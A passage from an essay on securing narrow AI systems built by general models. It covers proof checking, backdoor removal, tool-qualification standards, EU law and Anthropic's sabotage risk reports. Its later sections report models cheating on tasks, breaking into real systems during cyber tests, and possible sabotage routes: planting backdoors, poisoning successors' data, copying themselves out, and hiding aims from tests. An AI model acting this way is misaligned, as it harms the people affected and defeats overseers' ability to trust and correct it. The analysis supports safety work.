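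This partly answers Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check the work of a designer much more capable than they are. They have to understand what the designer has proved, but not the proof itself.

Reading a proof can take far more effort than reading the statement it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic announced a Lean proof of it that is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). At 200 lines an hour, a person would need more than 30 working years to read it.

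Mathematicians have begun to divide their work with AI in this way. For the paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (November 2026), agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version. The human author chose the questions, reviewed the text and proofs, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Lean checked every step of the paper's own argument, except for some comparisons that depend on other people's results. *EconCSLib* (2026), which applies the same approach to economics, notes that someone who reads Lean can check a theorem's statement reasonably quickly, while the proof may have hundreds of thousands of lines.

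### From proofs to safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply formal proof to most powerful software. They build on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. In their plan, AI systems would discover useful methods and turn them into such programs, and hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. They doubt that the finished programs would be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. A general model would therefore build an ordinary program.

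Proof is a good answer to the worry that the designer is dangerous, because a proof's validity does not depend on its author's aims. But Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controlling AI systems as capable as people, and they make the specifications sound too easy to write. They write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system could provably require the correct code and still be insecure because the code was easy to guess.

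Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which provides checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

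The evidence can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that critical systems need such evidence because tests alone depend too much on the test conditions. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent.

Suppose the connection to the bank drops just after the payroll program sends a payment, so the program sends it again. Whether the employee gets paid twice depends on how the bank treats repeated instructions. A proof about the program alone would not cover that, which is why the world model is needed.

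The framework is therefore most practical for narrow systems. An employer and a bank could describe a payment system in some detail, but nobody has a model of everything that a general agent with internet access might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, which is very hard to achieve for a system that can act in many ways.

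### Verified software written by AI

In 2026, a group of AI agents rewrote zlib in Lean. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026, in *Lean*), explains that their version passed the existing tests and came with a proof. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with the program and then decompressing it returns the original exactly.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not assume the code was safe, and let Claude attack the program with fuzzing tools. In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. That is impressive for a type of software with a long history of such errors.

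Claude did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing an enormous amount of data, and the program would crash trying to make room for it. The other was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs when it runs. The proofs assumed this code was correct.

Companies also use proofs for small, important components. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes a component of an Amazon data service that adds random noise to protect people's privacy and is backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof. It also describes work to verify SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library.

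Larger programs are harder to verify. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write and verify whole projects, using 43 multi-module examples. The agents' main weakness was organising an entire project rather than proving individual statements. A narrow product should therefore be easier for a developer model to verify, if its code is also small.

### What a proof can miss

The zlib theorem does not require the program to make data smaller, so a program that left data unchanged when compressing and decompressing it would satisfy the theorem. Similarly, a payroll program that paid nobody would satisfy a rule against paying anyone not on the staff list. The employer would need further rules, such as one requiring that each employee receive the right amount exactly once.

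No checker can confirm that a specification includes every rule it should. *Vero* includes an automatic audit that can determine whether any program could meet a specification, but people still had to check that the specifications matched what was intended. If a developer model writes the specification as well as the program, it could leave out the one rule that would expose a backdoor. That is a good reason for people to write the specification, or at least read every line of it, which is much easier for a payroll program than for an office assistant.

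An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of a program and prove that it gives the same results as the original. A proof like this could have exposed the placeholder that cut the number of file names Bun could hold. But the new version would keep any flaw in the original's results.

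The checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits exploited a mismatch between one function's compiled version and its official definition to make Lean display its usual marks of approval beside a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and a standard command showed that the proof relied on an extra assumption. Two bugs in July 2026 were more serious because they were in the kernel and allowed a proof of any statement, true or false. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that it did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the second, fixed six days later, did affect that procedure.

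An honest author is very unlikely to exploit a kernel bug by accident. A misaligned developer model might look for one, so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. A person first writes the statement in a trusted file. A separate tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, and several independently written kernels check the proof. One of these additional checkers comes from *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project that found a bug while trying to verify parts of Lean's kernel. Using several kernels makes an undetected error less likely but not impossible, since one false proof could exploit a different bug in each. People can also recheck old proofs whenever someone fixes a kernel, which takes very little effort.

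Even a perfect proof describes an idealised computer. It usually covers the program's results but not how long the program takes or how heavily it uses the processor, so it would not rule out the covert channels that Lampson described. It also assumes that the processor works as its designers say. Wheeler considered extending his rebuilding method to chips and found it would be difficult, because manufacturers may alter a layout without telling the designer and contracts can forbid designers from seeing parts of their own chips.

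Some narrow tasks have no formal specification. An engineer could prove that an X-ray classifier always answers either "tumour" or "no tumour", but not that the answer is right, because nobody has defined a tumour in terms of pixels.

### Why Rice's theorem allows proofs about programs

*Rice's theorem*, a mathematical result from 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever pays a stranger. If some programs have the property and others do not, no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not make checking impossible, because a method can still give correct answers for some programs.

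To see why, suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that pay strangers. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P in isolation, ignores its output, and then pays a stranger. The new program pays the stranger only if P eventually finishes, so the detector could be used to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

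The theorem rules out a detector that works on every program, but an employer can instead demand a proof of safety and reject any program that comes without one. Some rejected programs will be safe, but the developer model can rewrite them in a form that is easier to prove safe. For payroll this should be fairly easy, because the program only has to go through a finite staff list and do some arithmetic for each person. The theorem is a bigger obstacle for someone who receives a large, tangled program without a proof and wants to know whether it is safe.

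### Removing backdoors from trained models

A hospital can't get a proof that its X-ray classifier recognises tumours. It may also be unable to detect a backdoor, even by inspecting every weight, but it might still be able to remove one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

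They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum like the hours on a clock, and gets a random 15 percent of sums wrong. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. All three results will be right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of u and takes the most common final result, it will almost certainly be correct, even if the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

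A similar method works on a trained model if the true answers come close to a linear formula, in which each number in the input adds to the answer in proportion to its size. Suppose a user doesn't trust the model's answer for one input. The user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on those two, and extends the line to estimate the answer for the original input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each input the model receives looks random, so it is very unlikely to set off a rare backdoor.

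This also avoids a weakness in an older defence, which asks the model about slightly altered versions of the same input. A dishonest trainer can defeat that defence by corrupting the model's answers to all similar inputs.

The new method magnifies the model's ordinary errors when it extends the line. The proof therefore requires the model's answers to be about 20n times as accurate as the answer the user wants, where n is the number of input values. With 100 inputs, the model would have to be accurate to within 50 cents to guarantee an answer within $1,000.

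Goldwasser and colleagues also prove results for more complicated formulas and for shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of tests. These results might cover a simple loan classifier. But the proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible range, which isn't true of X-rays, and no one knows a simple formula that links an image's pixels to a diagnosis. When the true answers have no structure that the method can use, removing a backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model. A narrow task helps here only if it is also mathematically simple, in which case an ordinary program might work just as well.

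The hospital can also limit what a developer model can hide by choosing the images and running the training itself, so that the developer model only supplies the labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor that enters a model only through labels cannot have the kind of secret trigger that protects the strongest backdoors. The classifier can only learn a trigger that training can teach, and anyone with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise that trigger too. Kaneko tested this on four language models and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

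However, the hospital would need examples of images that contain the trigger, and the classifier's weights do not provide them. The hospital might find some by trying to make the classifier fail. Otherwise, it might get its first examples only after someone had used the backdoor.

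## How do safety engineering and law treat the tool that builds a system?

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and factory controls let engineers build with a software tool they don't trust, as long as they thoroughly check its output. To skip those checks, they need *tool qualification*, which is evidence that the tool itself can be trusted. European AI law instead mostly regulates AI systems according to their purpose, so it doesn't cover an ordinary program, even if a general model wrote all of it.

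### Aircraft

Aircraft makers usually write software to a standard called DO-178C. Its levels range from A, where a failure could cause a crash, down to D, where a failure would be minor. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify tools. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if engineers use it to meet one of DO-178C's objectives without verifying its output.

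How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on the software's level and on the errors the tool could make. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* describes the five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
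| Miss an error, when its results justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A general model that writes flight-control code belongs in the top row, because its mistakes could end up in the aircraft. At level A it would need TQL-1, so its makers would have had to develop it about as rigorously as the flight-control software. If the model also ran the tests and nobody checked the results, it would need qualification as a testing tool too.

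None of this applies if engineers verify the code as DO-178C requires, by reviewing it, testing it and tracing it to written requirements, as they would with a person's code. DO-178C doesn't require proof that a human programmer never makes mistakes, and it doesn't require that proof for a model whose code gets the same checks. Tracing is particularly useful against hidden functionality, such as a backdoor, because that code doesn't correspond to any written requirement.

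### Cars and industrial controls

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which combines two ratings of a tool. *Tool impact* is TI2 if a fault in the tool could put an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to catch one, and TI1 if it couldn't. *Tool error detection* rates the engineers' confidence that they would prevent or catch such a fault. Siemens, which sells engineering software, describes TD1 as high confidence, TD2 as medium confidence and TD3 as everything else.

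Together the ratings give a *tool confidence level*, or TCL, as Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* explains:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification. A TCL1 tool doesn't, because either it can't do any harm or engineers will very probably catch its errors. The level refers to how much confidence engineers need to have in the tool, and TCL1 is the lowest.

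IEC 61508, a general standard that many makers of industrial controls use, sorts tools into three classes by how they could affect the finished program. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool, such as one that measures how much of a program the tests cover, could fail to reveal an error but couldn't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces something that becomes part of the program. A general model that writes code is therefore T3. For a T3 tool, the manufacturer needs evidence that the tool does what its documentation says, or effective measures to control the failures it might cause.

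### A general model writes brake-control code

Suppose a carmaker has a general model write the code that controls how hard each wheel brakes on a slippery road. A mistake in that code could lock the wheels or release the brakes, so the model's tool impact is TI2, however good it is.

In one version of the project, engineers who did not work with the model write tests from the requirements, review every line, and try the code in simulators and then in cars on ice. If the carmaker can justify high confidence that this work would catch the model's errors, the rating is TD1 and the model is a TCL1 tool. A TCL1 tool needs no formal qualification, as Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* confirms, so the carmaker could use a model it knows almost nothing about.

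That depends on the verification being independent. The carmaker would struggle to justify TD1 if the same model wrote the tests, because the model could miss the same danger twice, as Kimi-K3 did with its settings importer.

In the other version, the carmaker skips the verification and installs whatever the model writes. Nobody is then likely to catch an error, so the rating is TD3 and the model is a TCL3 tool, which has to be qualified. itemis, a German software company, lists four methods that ISO 26262 allows:

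- **Increased confidence from use.** The carmaker would need a record of the same version of the model doing similar work, and AI companies often replace a model before anyone could build one up.
- **Evaluation of the tool's development process.** The AI company would have to let outsiders examine how it trained the model, and they would need some standard to judge the training against.
- **Validation of the tool.** Engineers would test the model against its own specification, but a general model has no specification that says which program is right for each request.
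- **Development to a safety standard.** Such standards expect engineers to design a tool from requirements, whereas a general model gets most of its abilities from training.

Carmakers normally assign brakes to the highest of ISO 26262's four safety levels. For a TCL3 tool at that level, the standard recommends two methods, validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard, more strongly than the other two.

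Qualifying the model makes little sense here. To validate it, engineers would have to verify thousands of programs, when the carmaker needs only one. Suppose the model wrote 3,000 brake-control programs and the engineers found no dangerous error in any of them. By the 3/n rule for random tests, the carmaker could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's programs would be dangerous. Qualifying a compiler, by contrast, is worthwhile because many projects can rely on the same compiler for years.

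### New versions and varying output

In aviation, a model that generates code would need the strictest category of qualification only if the code is level A software and engineers don't verify it. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a paper about using general models to write software for physical machines, is therefore too sweeping when it argues that code-generating models would need this category because their code might contain bugs.

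The paper is more convincing about updates. Each new version of a tool must be qualified again, which is slow and expensive. IEC 61508 makes this somewhat easier by letting a manufacturer reuse evidence from an earlier version if the new one is unlikely to contain significant new faults. A compiler maker can list what it changed and argue that nothing else is different. An AI company can't easily do the same after retraining a model, because training may alter billions of numbers at once. A carmaker could avoid updates by downloading an open-weight model and keeping that version, but it would miss any improvements.

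A general model may also write a different program each time it receives the same request, and small changes in wording can affect the result. Engineers validating the model therefore have to consider a range of possible programs for each request, whereas a conventional compiler would produce one. The variation matters much less if they verify the output instead, because a saved brake-control program stays the same and they can test it for as long as they like.

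Some research already focuses on the output. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checks C++ code from several models against MISRA C++, a set of rules that forbid risky ways of writing code for critical systems. Software can check many of these rules automatically, but a program that follows them all can still do the wrong thing, such as braking the wrong wheel.

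Aviation regulators' guidance on DO-178C is older than today's general models. The US FAA's *AC 20-115D* (July 2017) closely matches its European counterpart in technical content. An aircraft maker using a general model can still follow the guidance by fully verifying the code the model writes. The guidance is much less help to a company that wants to rely on the model and verify less.

### Tools that might have aims

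These standards deal with tools that make mistakes, but a misaligned developer model might deliberately put a flaw where the tests won't find it. Even if a carmaker is right to claim TD1 for the model's accidental errors, the claim could be badly wrong for sabotage.

A good record is also weaker evidence about a tool that has aims. A model waiting for one valuable opportunity would write thousands of sound programs first, and would look more trustworthy with each one. Passing validation is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being validated, as Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test.

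The standards still give some protection, because a reviewer who traces every line to a requirement may find a backdoor even without suspecting one. If the developer model might be misaligned, the carmaker should rate its checks by their chance of catching a deliberately hidden flaw. ISO 26262's rating doesn't require that.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable data, keep detailed records and allow for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring.

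Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk of harm. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four conditions, of which a system must meet at least one:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- it prepares material for someone else's assessment

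Another law firm, Freshfields, cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table might therefore qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, even though ranking is also limited in scope.

The exemption never applies to a system on the high-risk list that profiles people, for example by automatically assessing their performance at work. Such a system is always high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would also deny the exemption to part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone. Under those guidelines, an employer couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the ranking of applicants among several narrow agents. Having a person approve each decision doesn't take a system off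 the high-risk list either, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must still document their reasoning before releasing the system, and they must register it in a public database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified the registration duty but kept it.

"Narrow" in Article 6(3) describes what a system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base a system's purpose on its provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general model packaged and sold only for copying CVs into tables could perhaps qualify as narrow, even though it could also rank the applicants if asked. Hidden functionality would not affect the provider's assessment either, because the provider wouldn't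 know about it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission had not yet adopted a final version when it published this draft.

The exemption doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law. The hospital's X-ray classifier would normally be one of these, since it is a medical device. For AI in car brakes, the AI Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to vehicle law. The 2026 regulation extended this approach to machinery.

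It also postponed the high-risk rules, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and by 12 months to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

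### Duties on general models

Companies that provide general models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They must document each model, give information to firms that build it into their own AI systems, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most capable models must also test those models and protect them from theft, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents.

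A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. It requires companies to name who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks these large-scale risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

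### Does the law reach the payroll program?

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules almost certainly don't apply to a payroll program that multiplies hours by wages and looks up a tax rate, even if a general model wrote it. They cover only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The payroll program follows fixed rules, and the Commission's draft guidelines note that many programs don't meet the Act's definition.

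An introductory passage in the Act says that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A general model is not a natural person, so someone could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply to a program it wrote. The argument is weak, because the program would still have to meet the definition, which requires the ability to infer, and being written by a model doesn't give code that ability. But the passage suggests that its drafters assumed people wrote ordinary software.

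The duties on general models apply to the AI company, not to the program the model writes. The company must give information to firms that build its model into an AI system, but this doesn't cover an employer that has only used the model to write code. The duty to assess large-scale risks is more relevant, because a model that put a backdoor in every payroll program it wrote could plausibly be a risk the company should have looked for. Even then, the assessment would cover the model in general, not whether a particular employer's program was safe.

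The law reaches further when the artifact is itself a high-risk AI system, like the X-ray classifier. Its provider must have a written agreement with any supplier of models, tools or services "used or integrated in" the system, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this rule. The rule clearly covers a general model that runs inside the classifier, but less clearly one that only wrote the training code, because that model is arguably used to make the system rather than used in it. If the rule does cover such a model, it is the closest the Act comes to tool qualification, although it requires the supplier to provide information and access, not proof that its model can be trusted.

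A separate European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for digital products, including ordinary software. A company that sells payroll software will have to meet them whether a person or a model wrote the code. An employer that has a general model write a program only for its own use usually won't, because it isn't putting a product on the market.

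## What risk is left if every released system is narrow?

An AI company that sold only narrow products would still use a general model internally to write code and help train the model's successors. Because the same model would build all the products, a single mistake or backdoor could end up in many of them. Narrowing each product's task does little to reduce either risk.

### What a general model could do inside an AI company

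Anthropic has assessed the danger from its own models several times. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by those models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.6, which staff were using heavily to write code and generate data.

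Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company lists eight ways this could happen. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult its hardest action would be. It also rates how much reassurance comes from evidence that Opus 4.6 is not inclined to try.

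| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Difficulty | Reassurance from lack of inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work across safety research | Many | Low | Strong |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Few | High | Moderate |
| Leaving backdoors in code for later misaligned models | Few | High | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Some | Moderate | Strong |
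| Copying itself to outside computers and running there | Few | High | Moderate |
| Running inside the company without permission for a long time | Some | High | Moderate |
| Sabotaging research at other AI companies | Varies | Varies | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Many | Moderate | Strong |

The reassurance is generally weaker where the model could cause harm with a few well-chosen actions than where it would have to misbehave often, because tests and everyday use would probably expose frequent misbehavior.

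Selling only narrow products would mostly remove the last two pathways, because other AI companies and governments would have programs that the general model wrote but not the model itself. It would do almost nothing about the other six, which all start inside Anthropic. The company expects a substantial share of the total risk to come from its own use of its models, because there they get powerful permissions earliest, large amounts of computing power are accessible, and sabotage could most affect later AI systems.

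The backdoor pathway resembles the payroll example, except that the customer is Anthropic. A model could leave flaws in the company's systems that later models would find easily and people would not. Anthropic thought this would take a lot of skill, because a planted flaw achieves little unless it adds much to the existing vulnerabilities. It also saw no such behaviour when it tested Opus 4.6 on simulated changes to important internal code.

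To poison a later model's training data, Opus 4.6 would have to supply enough bad examples to change that model's aims, while keeping each example subtle and the total amount of suspicious data small. Anthropic thought a single lapse could not do this, because Opus 4.6 would need to produce far more data than fits in one conversation. Anthropic also did not expect very subtle poison to cause acute harm, even in large quantities, because it would have to compete with ordinary training on clean data.

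That last argument now looks weaker. Clarke and colleagues have since found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor instead of diluting it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that Claude, when told to, could write harmful training data that passed a safety screen. Both groups tested the data on small models, so neither result shows that Opus 4.6 could have corrupted its successor.

### Why "very low but not negligible"?

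Anthropic gave several reasons for its rating. It thought its training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous aims that the model would pursue consistently, and it found no sign of such aims when it tested Opus 4.6. It thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from those tests, and too limited at concealed reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm before someone noticed. It did not consider the risk negligible, partly because a model might behave badly only in rare situations that the tests had missed.

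These arguments depend on one another. In particular, a clean test result means much less if the model can recognise the test and behave well until it ends. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, focused on this weakness in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR agreed with the overall rating but was "uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden its aims. It expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial.

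METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR cautions that the comparison was not rigorous. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than planting backdoors for successor models, but tests that missed the cheating could also have missed something worse.

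METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought in the end that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

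In its review of an earlier draft, published together with this one, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic did not explain why poisoned data would struggle to compete with clean data. In hindsight, it is a pity that METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January, during a test, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Anthropic did not discover this until August. The lack of known incidents was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in March, although the test incident doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use.

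### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which also covers models that only its staff can use, gave the risk of sabotage the same rating, very low but not negligible. By April the company had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from that model at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

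Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far. But the model was also better at getting around restrictions, and staff let it work with less supervision. The company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant danger with Mythos Preview but said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

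Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only a small group of customers, and it considered the risk from outside use low enough to leave those pathways out of the assessment, but the overall risk rating still rose. Nobody knows how much higher it would have been after a general release, but Anthropic judged that the restriction did not make up for the increase in capability.

Over the summer, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had broken into or interfered with real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's cases eventually numbered four, all in tests built by an outside company. In these tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

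The British institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

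Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites as causes poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". Fetching one piece of data is a very narrow task, but the models still had all their general abilities and access to the internet, so the narrow assignment did little to contain them.

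In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The assessment, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers Mythos 5 and the more capable Model 2, which the company was keeping for internal use. Its central claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic also considers outside use less likely to lead to catastrophe than use within the company.

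thezvi points out that Anthropic's arguments, taken at face value, add up to "very low", and that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The change therefore reflects doubt about the evidence more than any discovery that the models were plotting sabotage. He agrees with "low" but doubts that eight pathways can stand in for everything that might go wrong. His counterexample is a series of failures at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, in which most of the harm was incidental.

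Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they criticized the method but agreed that the risk was low.

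METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. It concludes that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that these models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Releasing only narrow products would not protect against this danger, because it comes from how the company uses its general models in research.

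### Keeping the general model in-house

In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many of them no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

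Anthropic's answer is consistent with its risk reports and applies equally to a policy of releasing only narrow products. Under that policy, the general model stays in-house to build those products, which reduces some dangers and worsens others compared with releasing the model publicly.

Thieves are about as likely to steal a general model's weights if the company keeps the model in-house as if it sells access to it. A company that sells access normally keeps the weights on its own computers, so a thief has to break in either way. Keeping the model in-house does stop outsiders from training an imitation on its answers. But a company may keep a model that it would be unwilling to release, as Anthropic and OpenAI staff were proposing, and a thief would then get something more dangerous than a model the company would release.

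Misuse is probably less of a problem with internal use, because so few people have access. If one person in 100,000 would try to do serious harm with a general model, we would expect about 1,000 such people among 100 million users but 0.02 among 2,000 employees. Each malicious employee would have to be 50,000 times as dangerous as a malicious user for the total harm to be the same.

Employees can be much more dangerous than customers, though perhaps not by that much. Some can reach the company's most sensitive systems, and some can use models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's February risk report, for instance, assesses a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. The calculation also assumes that the danger comes from a rogue individual. If a company's leaders misused a model that nobody else had, there might be no one able to stop them. Anthropic warns that rapid automated research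 under human control could upset the balance of power within and between countries.

The clearest drawback of keeping a general model internal is the loss of outside scrutiny. When a model is public, millions of people may come across its faults, and researchers can test it without the company's permission. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 came partly from such scrutiny. If Anthropic sold only payroll programs and X-ray classifiers, customers could examine those products but would learn very little about the model that built them.

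A company can instead let outsiders assess its risks from the inside. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team in October, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. This is much better than reviewing a document the company wrote.

Readers still can't check much of the result themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public has to trust that they follow from the removed evidence.

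Binding rules could help, but Anthropic has few that cover its internal use of AI. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, has complained that the compliance framework Anthropic created alongside its main safety policy contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### Many narrow systems, one author

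If outsiders could not use general models, they would have to get AI-written software from the few companies that had them. Releasing only narrow products could therefore mean that more of the world's software comes from the same few sources. This could increase the risk of what engineers call *common-cause failure*, in which supposedly separate systems fail together for the same reason.

A hospital might use ten narrow systems for tasks such as payroll, appointments and X-ray reading. If each fails on 1 percent of days, the hospital has an average of one failure every ten days. How often all ten fail on the same day depends entirely on how correlated the failures are.

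| How the failures are related | Days with at least one failure | Days when all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
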